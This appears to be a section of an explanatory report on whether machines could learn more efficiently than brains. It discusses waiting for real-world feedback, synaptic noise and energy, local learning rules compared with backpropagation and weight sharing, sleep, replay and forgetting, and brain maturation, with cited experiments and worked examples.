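A fast learner also has to wait for the world to respond. AlphaGo Zero could play about 5 million games because a simulated Go board updates immediately. But a cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, so a robot learning to catch falling cups would need at least five days to make a million attempts, however fast it computes. A thousand robots could make the same attempts in under eight minutes, but this wouldn't reduce the number of attempts needed.

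Even a little waiting can cancel most of the benefit of speed. Suppose a person spends 10% of 30 years of learning waiting for things to happen, and a machine does everything else 4,000 times as fast. The machine would still need about three years, compared with about three days if there were no waiting. To shorten this, its developers would have to run more experiments in parallel or replace the world with a simulation. A simulation takes extra computation, and the machine can learn from it only what its designers put into it.

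Some of these delays exist because people are slow. Zheng and Meister point out that engineers designed roads and intersections for drivers who process 10 bits per second, and suggest that people could rebuild them for faster machines once humans no longer drive. Nobody can redesign how crops grow or diseases progress in the same way. Skills that depend on these processes will stay slow to learn from direct experience, although a machine could learn more from each observation by thinking about it for longer.

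### Why synapses fail

Noise in the brain starts with ion channels, the proteins that produce a neuron's spikes by opening and closing pores in its membrane. They are so small that heat alone can open or close them, and Scientific American compares them to screen doors on a windy day. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often but would take more energy to open, so neurons use many loose ones, whose combined effect determines whether the neuron fires. The thinnest axons have so few channels that one opening by accident can set off a spike. These axons probably produce about six false spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

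Synapses add noise of their own. When a spike arrives, calcium flows into the end of the axon and may cause it to release a packet of chemicals. Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton (2026), in *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity*, use a standard model of this process. A synapse has n release sites, each of which releases its packet with probability p, and each packet produces a response of size q. The average response and its variance (the average squared deviation from the average) are then

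average = npq and variance = np(1 − p)q².

The typical error, as a fraction of the average response, is the square root of (1 − p)/(np). With a release probability p of 20%, this error falls as n increases, as follows.

| Release sites | Typical error, relative to the average response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200% |
| 4 | 100% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 400 | 10% |

When a learner averages n independent signals, the error falls only by a factor of the square root of n, because the random errors only partly cancel. Halving the error takes four times as many signals, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many. If every signal uses the same amount of energy, the energy needed rises by the same factor.

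Levy and Baxter argued in 2002 that synaptic failures can make a neuron more energy-efficient. In Lennie's budget, about half the energy of a spike goes to the currents it sets off in other neurons, and a synapse that fails doesn't set off any. The receiving neuron may lose little information, because it adds up thousands of inputs and responds with a spike or nothing, so most of the detail in those inputs would disappear anyway.

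### The energy price of precision

Malkin and colleagues suggest that a single synapse can become more precise with much less extra energy than averaging requires. In their model, a synapse makes its response as precise as a fixed energy budget allows. Precision here is the squared average response divided by the variance, which equals n × p/(1 − p) for n release sites that each release with probability p. When the budget doubles, the synapse does best by doubling the number of release sites and raising the release odds, p/(1 − p), 16-fold. Precision then rises by a factor of 2 × 16 = 32, so it grows with the fifth power of energy. Halving the typical error therefore takes only about 32% more energy, compared with 300% more for averaging.

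They tested the model on five published sets of recordings from synapses in the visual cortex and hippocampus, made before and after the synapses changed strength. Most synapses seemed to have a larger budget afterwards, especially those that had changed most. A version of the model in which budgets grew with the size of the change predicted the later noise better than a version with fixed budgets or a simple rule in which variance rises in proportion to the average response.

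These results support a link between noise and an energy-like quantity, but Malkin and colleagues never measured energy. They inferred each energy budget from the noise, in arbitrary units, and the fifth power follows from the formula they chose for energy use. If that formula is wrong, the figure of 32% is wrong too. The model also covers only the sending side of the synapse, but a more reliable synapse would make the receiving neuron use more energy as well.

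Learning may therefore make synapses more reliable as well as stronger or weaker. If the brain spends its energy on making the most important synapses reliable, a synapse's reliability also indicates its importance. Schug, Benzing and Steger explored this idea in 2021 using simulated networks whose synapses could fail. Most of the energy went to a small set of important synapses, and making those harder to change helped the networks keep old skills while they learned new ones. The unreliable synapses remained free to learn. Noise is part of how these networks learn, and a machine that removed it would lose the information about importance unless it stored that information another way.

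### Noise that engineers add on purpose

Engineers sometimes make artificial networks less reliable to help them learn. Dropout, for example, switches off a random selection of units, often as many as half, for each training example. This forces the network to spread what it learns across many units, which makes it less likely to memorise accidental details of its examples. Dropout usually slows training, so it uses extra computation to get more out of limited data. Developers of large language models, who train their models on most of the text only once, often leave it out.

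Dropout only partly resembles synaptic failure, because engineers turn it off after training, whereas synapses keep failing while an animal uses what it has learned. But a brain has few examples for its number of synapses, and dropout helps most in that situation. A brain without noise might memorise too much unless it had some other protection.

Networks can tolerate another kind of noise, the small errors that low-precision training introduces throughout the calculation by rounding every number to a few bits. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model in 2024 largely with 8-bit numbers, which can take at most 256 values. In 2025 Nvidia reported training a language model mostly with 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values, and getting accuracy close to that of an 8-bit version. For comparison, Zheng and Meister use an estimate of about 5 bits, or 32 levels, for the strength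 of a synapse.

Rounding can still stop a network from learning if it erases small adjustments. Suppose a parameter can change only in steps of 0.1 and each example should increase it by 0.01. Ordinary rounding turns every increase into zero, so the parameter never moves. Developers can avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the parameters or by rounding at random. With random rounding, the parameter has a one-in-ten chance of moving up a full step after each example. This makes individual adjustments noisier, but the average increase is still 0.01, so the network can learn.

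Low precision lets a chip perform more operations per second and per joule. It doesn't reduce the number of examples a network needs.

### Would a noiseless brain need fewer examples?

How much data neural noise wastes depends on how large the noise is relative to the variation in the world. Suppose someone is learning the typical size of a species of bird. The birds vary in size, and the learner's neurons add an error to each sighting. The number of sightings needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the variance in bird size plus the variance of the neural error. Without the neural noise, the learner would save a share of sightings equal to the neural variance divided by that sum.

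| Variance of the neural noise, compared with that of the birds | Sightings saved without the noise |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Nine times as large | 90% |

A brain can reduce its noise, and so move up this table, by averaging over more neurons. If noise with nine times the variance among birds arose separately in each neuron, averaging over 100 neurons would cut it to 0.09 times the variance among birds. A noiseless brain would then need only about 8% less data. The brain needs more neurons and energy to get this accuracy, but hardly any extra data.

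Averaging works only if the neurons make independent errors, since it can't remove an error they all share. Zheng and Meister mention that a single neuron deep in a monkey's cortex can tell two images apart as precisely as the whole monkey can. They take this as evidence that neurons are precise. It could also mean that the monkey gained little from pooling its neurons, as one would expect if they shared many errors. But some of what looks like shared noise may be a signal about something the experimenter can't see, such as an itch.

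A noiseless brain would probably need fewer examples to learn very fine distinctions, the kind that Padamsey's underfed mice struggled with when their neurons became less precise. For most other learning, removing the noise would likely reduce the number of examples needed by well under a factor of two, and could increase it if the noise also prevents the brain from memorising chance patterns. Language models run on hardware that makes almost no random errors, yet they need 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person.

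## What does the brain lose by changing each synapse from local signals only?

Averaging over many neurons can remove noise, but it can't give a synapse information that never reaches it. This limit and the brain's inability to share weights account for part of the factor of 3 to 100 that Forethought expects from removing physical constraints.

### How backpropagation works

In backpropagation, the usual method of training, a computer works backwards from the error in the output. For example, a chain of two connections might have strengths 3 and 0.5. An input of 2 then gives the middle unit a value of 6 and the output a value of 3, but the right answer is 5.

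1. The computer runs the input forward and stores the values 2, 6 and 3.
2. It subtracts the right answer from the output, which gives an error of −2.
3. For the second connection, it multiplies this error by the value that came in: −2 × 6 = −12.
4. To carry the error back to the middle unit, it multiplies by the strength of the second connection: −2 × 0.5 = −1.
5. For the first connection, it multiplies that result by the input: −1 × 2 = −2.
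6. It moves each strength by 1% of its result in the opposite direction, so 0.5 becomes 0.62 and 3 becomes 3.02.

The same input now gives about 3.7, which is closer to 5. In a deep network the computer repeats step 4 at every layer, so one backward pass provides an adjustment for every parameter.

Step 4 is the hardest for a brain, because the change at the first synapse depends on the strength of the second. Axons normally carry spikes in one direction, so the error would need its own return path, whose synapses stayed as strong as the matching forward ones even as those changed. Researchers call the need to keep these strengths matched the weight transport problem. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues add that the error would have to travel without affecting the neurons' ordinary activity, which no known feedback in the brain does (*Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep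 Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, 2018). The brain would also have to store the values from step 1 until the error arrived.

Yet brains do seem to correct synapses far from the error. Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, give the example of a child learning which sounds go with which letters. A parent's correction has to change synapses in both visual and auditory areas. A reward signal alone would do this very slowly, because it carries no information about which synapses to change.

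### Local rules on a hard task

Bartunov and colleagues tested two families of rules that avoid weight transport. Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random connections, which don't have to match the forward ones. Target propagation trains separate return connections to run each layer roughly in reverse. It uses them to calculate what each layer's activity should have been, and each layer then adjusts its own parameters to bring its activity closer to that target.

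Some versions performed nearly as well as backpropagation on handwritten digits and small photographs. The researchers then tried ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Training method | Photographs misclassified |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation, with weight sharing | 63.9% |
| Backpropagation, no weight sharing | 71.4% |
| Feedback alignment, no weight sharing | 93.1% |
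| Best version of target propagation, no weight sharing | 98.3% |
| Random guessing | 99.9% |

The best version of target propagation still used backpropagation for one layer. Without it, the error was 99.3%, barely better than guessing.

These failures may be weak evidence about the brain, which recognises objects very well. Engineers had spent years adapting network designs to backpropagation, and Bartunov and colleagues thought it premature to conclude that target propagation could never work on ImageNet. But the results show that a rule can do nearly as well as backpropagation on easy tasks and fail on a harder one.

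### What weight sharing adds

A convolutional network, a standard design for images, applies one small set of parameters at every position in a picture. Once it has learned to detect an edge in one corner, it can detect that edge anywhere. Transformers also apply the same parameters to every token. Synapses are separate physical objects, and one can't directly copy its strength to another, so a brain might have to learn to detect the same edge separately at many positions.

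Weight sharing saves memory. It also lets a network learn more from each picture, because every position helps to train the same few parameters. It doesn't reduce the number of multiplications needed to process a picture.

In *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021) kept backpropagation and the pattern of connections but gave each position its own parameters instead of sharing them across positions. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 63.5% to 46.7%.

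They first tried to make up the loss by showing each picture in several shifted positions, much as eye movements shift the image on the retina. They did this only with smaller pictures, because the ImageNet version would have taken almost three months. Sixteen shifted copies of each picture recovered roughly half to two-thirds of the lost accuracy. A network without weight sharing can therefore use 16 times as much computation and still be less accurate than one with it.

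A sleep-like phase worked better and needed no extra pictures. While training was paused, extra connections within each layer gave groups of neurons the same activity. A simple local rule could then pull the strengths of corresponding synapses towards their average.

| Pictures between pauses | Accuracy on ImageNet | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 46.7% | none |
| 25,600 | 54.5% | 46% |
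| 2,560 | 59.3% | 75% |
| 256 | 61.7% | 89% |
| Full weight sharing | 63.5% | all |

A person who saw one picture a second would see 57,600 in a 16-hour day, more than twice the longest interval tested. If the brain averaged its synapses only at night, it might recover less than half of the loss. But Pogodin and colleagues point out that a network could go longer between pauses if it changed its parameters more slowly. The scheme also needs very precise connections between neurons. In the large experiments, the researchers set the parameters to their average directly instead of simulating the local rule.

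### Has the gap narrowed?

Local rules have come much closer to backpropagation since 2018, but the most successful ones are only partly local. One approach is predictive coding, in which each layer predicts the activity of the next. The neurons settle into a state that reduces the prediction errors, and each synapse then changes according to the error next to it. Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, found that the standard version performed worse in deeper networks, while modified versions matched backpropagation in a 10-layer network. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, trained networks of up to 128 layers, though only on simple tasks.

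Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, applied the method to full-size ImageNet pictures. They nudged the output slightly towards or away from the right answer, let the network settle, and used the resulting state to adjust the parameters. Their 10-layer network misclassified 33.8% of pictures, compared with 32.4% for backpropagation. But the network was convolutional, so it shared weights, and the errors travelled back through connections that matched the forward ones.

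It also needed more computation. The researchers found that settling works best with about as many rounds as the network has layers, and their most accurate version settles twice for each picture. On an ordinary chip, learning from each picture would therefore take very roughly 20 times as much computation as with backpropagation. An analog device might avoid most of the extra computation because its physics would do the settling.

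For language models, researchers have mostly cut the network into a few blocks. Backpropagation still runs within each block, but no error passes between blocks. In *SOLO*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 2 billion parameters this way. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With four blocks, perplexity was 11.2% worse than with backpropagation through the whole network at 340 million parameters, but only 6.1% worse at 2 billion. Part of this success came from giving every block a copy of the final output layer, an approach that wouldn't work directly for separate synapses.

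Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, found that the loss in quality more than doubled with four blocks instead of two. Each block learned to predict the next token by itself and did little to prepare information for later blocks. Wider layers may help, as *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) reports for networks that learn without labels, but they take more computation.

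The Chinchilla law can roughly convert such losses into computation. In Moon and colleagues' best four-block model with about 400 million parameters, the error was 0.062 higher than with backpropagation. With the corrected constants, backpropagation could have reached that higher error with about 30% less computation. The blocks' temporary output layers also added 48% to the computation. Together, the higher error and the added computation make local training about half as compute-efficient as backpropagation. A brain's synapses face a much stricter limit than four large blocks, so this figure may understate how much efficiency the brain loses.

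The signals that change a synapse also have to be local in time. A computer can trace an error back to something the network processed many steps earlier. In preliminary experiments, *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) tested a language model without this ability, and the model's error on English text rose from about 0.65 to between 0.75 and 1.05. It could still model language but could no longer match concepts between languages.

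A survey in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) found no published strictly local learning rule that matches backpropagation on full ImageNet or a GPT-class language model with comparable training computation.

Developers may still choose local training because blocks that don't wait for errors from later blocks can update in parallel and need less memory. Yin and colleagues used the freed memory to train up to 1.44 times as fast as backpropagation on the same arrangement of chips.

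### When a local rule learns better

Backpropagation may also be the wrong standard for a brain, which has to learn from single experiences. Song, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024) that a brain-like rule does this better than backpropagation. They imagine a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured, so it smells the salmon but doesn't hear the water. Backpropagation would weaken the connections leading from the sight of the river to the sound. Some of those connections also lead to the smell, so the bear would expect less salmon next time.

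In their alternative, prospective configuration, the network holds its input and the correct output fixed while the neurons in between settle into activity that fits both. The synapses change only after this settling, to make that activity more likely next time. In the bear's case, the settled activity would lower the expectation of salmon, so the synapses compensate in the same lesson.

Song and colleagues compared the two rules in predictive coding networks and matching ordinary networks, choosing the best learning rate for each. Prospective configuration learned faster when the network updated after every example, and it did better with few examples per category. It forgot less when two tasks alternated and adapted better when the researchers kept changing what some of the outputs meant. It also did better on three simple control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart.

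These are the conditions in which animals learn, but the networks were small. The main ones had 32 neurons in each hidden layer and classified small grey pictures of clothes. Song and colleagues avoided the largest networks for this task because those exceed 95% accuracy whichever rule trains them. The advantage may therefore shrink as networks grow. Kerjan and colleagues found another reason for doubt. A related method that sets the outputs directly did about as well as nudging on an easier image task but much worse on shrunken ImageNet pictures.

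The rule also reduces the data needed for learning more easily than it reduces the computation. Settling usually took about 60 rounds, each comparable in computation to a pass forward and back through the network. On an ordinary chip, a network using the rule would have to learn from about a sixtieth as many examples to match backpropagation's total computation. Song and colleagues cite a newer version that updates the synapses after every round and runs about as fast as backpropagation.

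### Do the experiments support a gain of 3 to 100?

Most of these experiments compare accuracy after similar amounts of training, whereas Forethought's range refers to computation. The results that can be roughly converted to computation give a factor of about 2 for language models in four blocks, about 20 for predictive coding on ImageNet, and more than 16 for networks without weight sharing on small pictures. These results make a gain of 3 to 20 plausible, but none supports a figure near 100. It would be a mistake to multiply the factors together, because they come from different tasks and a sleep-like phase can recover much of the loss from separate weights.

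The gain might also be close to zero. Language models already use both backpropagation and weight sharing, yet they need far more data than people, so removing these two limits is not enough to make a learner data-efficient. This comparison doesn't prove that the brain's rule is better, because The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* attributes much of animals' data efficiency to wiring produced by evolution.

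According to *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, the brain's actual learning rule remains unknown because nobody can directly record changes at large numbers of synapses. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* proposes a circuit that could let the cortex approximate backpropagation while it keeps working. A machine would gain little from using backpropagation if brains have such a circuit. But if they use something like prospective configuration, switching to backpropagation could save computation but make learning from a few examples worse.

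## Is sleep lost learning time?

Someone who gave up 8 hours of sleep a day would have at most 1.5 times as many hours for learning, so sleep accounts for little of the gain that Forethought expects.

Without sleep, a child could fit the waking hours of an 18-year childhood into 12 years, but would still need the same amount of experience. The usual estimate of lifetime learning compute includes time asleep, and excluding that time would lower the estimate only from 1e24 to 6.7e23 FLOP.

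Even this small gain requires each hour of learning to stay as productive without sleep. If each hour became a third less productive, a person would learn only as much in 24 hours as they do now in 16.

### What a missed night does to memory

*Sleep Deprivation and Memory* (Newbury, Crowley and colleagues, 2021) combined experiments in which people went without sleep for at least one whole night, either before or after learning something. The table gives the harm to memory in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores normally vary. The adjusted figures allow for studies that probably found little harm and went unpublished. The last column shows where the average sleep-deprived person would rank among 100 people who had slept, counting from the bottom, so a rank of 50 would mean no harm.

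| Missed night | People tested | Harm | Adjusted harm | Rank, from adjusted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 927 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 32 |
| After learning | 1,616 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 43 |

Most research on sleep and memory concerns how sleep strengthens existing memories, according to *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss*. But missing sleep before learning harms memory more than twice as much as missing it afterward.

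When people missed the night after learning, the harm was 0.41 if they took the test straight away but 0.18 if they first had at least one normal night. Sleeping a night late may therefore still provide some of the benefit. Tiredness during the test could also explain part of the difference, as could new experiences during the night awake that interfere with what people have learned. Skills such as tapping a sequence with the fingers suffered more (0.45) than memory for facts and events (0.22).

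The evidence is weaker than you might expect from the number of studies. On average, a study of sleep loss after learning had only a 14% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Newbury and colleagues found. The studies with the fullest reports of whom they excluded showed no clear harm. Studies of sleep loss before learning had, on average, a 55% chance of detecting the effect.

These experiments also test brains that need sleep and don't get it. A brain with no need for sleep wouldn't be tired, so we can't use the harm from a missed night to predict how well it would learn, which depends on what sleep does.

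### Replay

One theory is that sleep moves memories from the hippocampus to the cortex. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and keeps them separate from older knowledge. During sleep, mainly in the deep stage called slow-wave sleep, the hippocampus replays these experiences, and the cortex gradually connects them with existing knowledge.

The hippocampus contains place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. In 1994, Wilson and McNaughton found from recordings that these cells replay their activity from a maze when the animal later sleeps, as *Phasor Agents* (2026) recounts.

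Researchers have tried to trigger replay to find out whether it helps memory. In a 2007 experiment by Björn Rasch and colleagues, people learned the positions of pairs of cards while smelling a rose scent. They remembered the positions better if the researchers released the scent again during slow-wave sleep. The scent made no difference to people who hadn't smelled it while learning, so it probably worked by reactivating the memory.

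Newbury and colleagues describe an experiment in which amnesic patients with hippocampal damage learned a finger-tapping sequence as well as healthy people did, but only the healthy people benefited from the night that followed. The hippocampus may therefore help to consolidate even skills that people can learn without it.

Replay also happens while people are awake and resting. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which signs of replay during rest predicted better planning afterwards. If rest is enough for some replay, then replay may not require being cut off from the world for eight hours.

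### Weaker synapses

Tononi and Cirelli (2012), in *Time to Be SHY?*, defend another theory, the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, according to which learning while awake strengthens synapses more than it weakens them. Stronger synapses use more energy and leave less room for further strengthening. A neuron with too many strong inputs also responds to so many patterns that its response no longer distinguishes them. On this theory, the brain needs sleep to weaken its synapses overall, which restores its ability to learn.

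Measurements in mice support the first part of this. *Effects of sleep and waking on the synaptic ultrastructure* reports on 6,305 synapses from the cortex of 12 young mice. After about seven hours of sleep, the area where the two neurons meet was about 18% smaller on average than after a similar time awake. Synapses were the same size in mice that had stayed awake naturally at night and mice that had been kept awake during the day with new objects, so neither stress nor the time of day explains the difference.

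*Structural synaptic plasticity across sleep and wake* reports that the shrinking affected the small and medium synapses, about 80% of the total, and spared the largest. If the largest synapses hold the best-established memories, sleep could make room for new learning without erasing those memories.

There is less evidence that the weakening helps an animal learn. In *Erasing Synapses in Sleep*, a review that preceded the mouse measurements, Frank (2012) called the hypothesis elegant but its mechanism mysterious and its functional significance unknown. Measuring the size of synapses can't settle its functional significance. *Linking Network Activity to Synaptic Plasticity during Sleep* describes evidence on both sides.

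The hypothesis would explain why sleep loss does more harm before learning than after, since a brain that hasn't slept would have less room for new memories. In one experiment, people's ability to learn fell over six hours awake, but a nap restored it.

Replay and the weakening of synapses may also be parts of the same process. In Tononi and Cirelli's account, the sleeping brain reactivates old and new memories, spares the synapses that respond most strongly and consistently, and weakens the rest.

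### Sleep without learning

Some of the need for sleep may have nothing to do with memory. In *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep* (2025), Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues traced the pressure to sleep in fruit flies to mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce most of its ATP. Mitochondria make ATP by passing electrons from food to oxygen. When a cell already has plenty of ATP, the electrons back up, and some leak out and form reactive molecules that damage the cell's membranes.

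*A half-center oscillator regulates sleep pressure* describes a small group of neurons that put flies to sleep. These neurons are less active while a fly is awake, so they use little ATP and leak more electrons. They can detect the products of the resulting damage, and the paper describes these products as the signal that leads the neurons to put the fly to sleep.

After 12 hours without sleep, genes for energy production in mitochondria were more active in these neurons, but the researchers found no such change in the other brain cells they examined. They then altered the balance of electrons directly. The neurons' mitochondria used up more electrons when the researchers added certain proteins, and this reduced sleep. A light-driven pump that powered ATP production without electrons from food increased sleep, because it left more electrons unused.

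Sarnataro and colleagues suggest that sleep first evolved to meet a metabolic need and later acquired functions such as memory consolidation. They point out that how much mammals sleep is related to how much oxygen they use per unit of body weight, and that overwhelming tiredness is a common symptom of mitochondrial disease in people.

The experiments are good evidence about what makes a fly sleepy, but they don't show everything that happens once it is asleep. Consolidation could be important now even if sleep acquired that function late. A machine doesn't need to stop learning for the metabolic part of sleep, though, because a chip has no mitochondria to protect.

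### Why networks forget

A machine may still need some of what sleep does for memory. Artificial networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting because learning new skills changes the parameters that old ones rely on.

A network with two inputs and two weights is enough to show the problem. Its output is the sum of the weights whose inputs are on. In the old lesson both inputs are on, and in the new one only the first is. The right output is 1 in both cases.

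| Stage of training | First weight | Second weight | Output, old lesson | Output, new lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the old lesson | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After the new lesson alone | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| After alternating between them | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The new lesson raises the first weight to 1, which makes the old answer wrong. Lowering the second weight to 0 would fix it, but the new lesson never uses that weight, so training on it leaves that weight unchanged. Interleaving, or mixing old examples with new ones, brings the old error back into training, and the network finds weights that suit both lessons.

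The same thing happens in larger networks. In *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, training a simulated network on a second task reduced its performance on the first to chance. Interleaving the two tasks let the network learn the second without forgetting the first.

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly used this problem to explain why the brain has two memory systems. If the cortex learned each new experience quickly, it would overwrite existing knowledge. Instead, the hippocampus stores the experience and replays it many times, so the cortex can learn it slowly, interleaved with other experiences.

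Interleaving takes extra computation. If a network learns a series of equally large tasks and repeats all the earlier ones each time it learns another, five tasks take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units of training instead of 5, and a hundred tasks take 5,050 instead of 100. Interleaving also requires keeping all the old data.

Researchers have looked for more efficient methods. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* mentions freezing the synapses that matter most for old memories, which limits what a network can learn later. Another is to train a network to generate imitations of its old examples and replay those. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020) reports that this is surprisingly efficient on toy examples.

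### A network that sleeps

In *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) tried to protect a network's old skills without replaying any stored examples. They trained the network on a task with backpropagation, then put it through a sleep-like phase before the next task.

1. They made each unit either fire or stay silent, like a neuron.
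2. They fed the network random dots. A dot was more likely to appear where the training pictures had been bright on average, but the dots didn't form any particular picture.
3. They strengthened a connection when the sending unit and then the receiving unit fired, and weakened it when the receiving unit fired without the sending one.

The network's existing connections determined which units fired together, so old memories could become active again without the old pictures. In a small test network, this phase restored skills that had seemed lost, mainly by weakening connections that caused one task to interfere with another. The result looks like replay combined with synaptic weakening.

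The main tests used sets of pictures in ten categories, which the networks learned two at a time. The table gives the percentage of pictures the networks classified correctly after learning all five pairs.

| Training | Digits | Clothes | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 19% | 20% | 19% |
| With the sleep-like phase | 48% | 42% | 45% |
| With 0.75% of the old pictures stored and replayed | 80% | 55% | 39% |
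| With both | 86% | 68% | 58% |
| All tasks together | 98% | 88% | 72% |

Without help, the networks remembered little more than the last two categories and scored about 20%. The sleep-like phase more than doubled the score, but replaying a few real pictures worked better for digits and clothes. So did a method that protects old skills during training, which scored 77% on digits and 58% on clothes without a sleep-like phase.

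Recovering the old learning meant losing some of the new. A network trained on photographs of birds, first half the species and then the other half, scored 5% on the first half and 95% on the second. With the sleep-like phase, it scored 63% and 45%. The scores were much more balanced, but their average rose only from 50% to 54%.

Tadros and colleagues say that, for each additional task, the sleep-like phase takes about as much computation as the training, so a network that used it would need roughly twice as much computation to learn the same series of tasks. They expect that they could reduce this.

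### Offline phases for language models

Developers of language models avoid much of the problem by mixing their training data, so that history, mathematics and computer code appear throughout training. The problem returns when they want to teach a finished model something new, because training only on the new material can cause forgetting and repeating the whole training is expensive. A model can also learn from text in its context window, but it loses what it learned when the window is cleared.

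Several recent methods use an offline phase, when the model receives no new input. In 2025 Lin and colleagues had a model process a text before users asked about it. According to Lee and colleagues, the model generated questions users were likely to ask and computed in advance what it would need to answer them. This shortens the wait for an answer but doesn't change the model's parameters.

Lee and colleagues' own method does store what the model has read, in fast weights that change as it reads. When the context window is full, the model goes over the text in it several times, updating these weights, and then clears the window. Afterwards it has to answer questions in a single pass, without seeing the text again.

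Two existing models were tested on arithmetic problems hidden in long texts. The table compares one pass over the text with four for Ouro and six for Jet-Nemotron.

| Model | Steps in the problem | Correct after one pass | Correct after several passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 6 | 42% | 62% |
| Ouro | 8 | 21% | 27% |
| Jet-Nemotron | 6 | 74% | 81% |
| Jet-Nemotron | 8 | 35% | 39% |

Every version of a model trained on the same examples in the same order, so the improvement came from extra computation, not extra data. But training time grew roughly in proportion to the number of passes, and a developer with plenty of examples might do better to use that computation to train on more of them. The method is also closer to thinking something over than to building a lifelong memory, since the fast weights start from zero with each new text.

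*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a sleep phase that makes a model's memories last longer. The model has several groups of parameters, some of which change often and others rarely, much like the temporary and permanent parts of a synapse in Li and van Rossum's energy-saving model. Before a fast group changes and loses what it holds, the model adds a few new parameters to a slower group. It trains these on text it generates itself until it can give the same answers as before, and keeps its older parameters frozen to protect what they store.

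In a test of this, models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, one after the other. A model that relied on its context window lost most of what it had gained. A model with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately, but it also grew with each consolidation, so some of its memory came from extra capacity.

In a second phase, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, the model writes its own practice material about what it has recently read. In one test, the model read a passage and then answered questions without access to it.

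| Training on one passage | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary training on the passage | 33% |
| Consolidation without dreaming | 36% |
| SEAL, an earlier method that also uses self-written material | 47% |
| Consolidation and dreaming | 49% |

The model learned much more from the same passage, but it needed more computation. To find useful dreams, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each promising one and checked whether the copy improved. The earlier method did nearly as well, so most of the improvement came from the practice material.

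### What a machine would still have to do

A machine does not need the metabolic part of sleep. It may not need a separate phase for weakening synapses either, because weight decay can have a similar effect during training with very little extra computation. Weight decay is less selective than sleep seems to be, however, since it also shrinks the largest parameters. A network that shares weights also does not need the sleep-like averaging that Pogodin and colleagues used to keep separate weights similar.

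Replay is harder to avoid. A machine that learns one thing after another has to revisit old material, generate a substitute for it, or otherwise protect old parameters. Repeating new material can also help it learn more from scarce data. Both kinds of replay take computation.

A machine can keep learning while it consolidates what it has already learned. The simplest way is to mix old examples into each round of training. Its owner could also copy the network, let one copy gather experience while the other consolidates, and then pass the new experience on. Running both copies takes twice as many chips, so this saves time but not computation. A brain can't copy itself, and it may have to shut out the world during replay because replay and seeing use the same neurons.

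The computation a machine could save therefore depends on how much of the night a brain spends on memory, which nobody knows. If learning required all eight hours of sleep, a machine that did the same work would save nothing. If it required only two, the machine would need 18 hours' worth of computation for each day of a person's learning instead of 24, a saving of a quarter. Even if sleep did nothing for memory, the machine would save at most a third.

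## Does slow maturation delay learning or improve it?

People spend their first two decades with an unfinished brain, while a machine can start with a full-size network. If the brain matures slowly only because it has to grow from cells, a machine loses nothing by skipping that stage. But some psychologists think children learn language so well because their brains are immature. If they are right, a machine that starts at full size might learn worse.

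### How a child's brain changes

A child's brain reaches its adult volume at around six. Synapse density peaks earlier, at two to three years, according to *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations*. The brain then removes many of these synapses through adolescence, a process called pruning. Meanwhile, axons gain a fatty insulation called myelin, which makes their signals travel faster. Myelin forms quickly until about the age of ten and more slowly into adulthood.

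Some abilities also have a critical period, a stage of development when the brain learns them more easily than it does later. If surgeons remove a child's cataract too late, the eye may never see sharply, even though its optics now work. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) report in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* that one in fifty adults has poor vision from uncorrected eye defects in childhood.

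*Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies* reports that the brain's glucose use reaches the adult rate at age two, climbs to twice that rate by three or four, and stays there until nine before falling. If computation rose in step with glucose use, counting those six years double would add about a fifth to the usual estimate of lifetime learning compute, which is far less than the uncertainty in that estimate.

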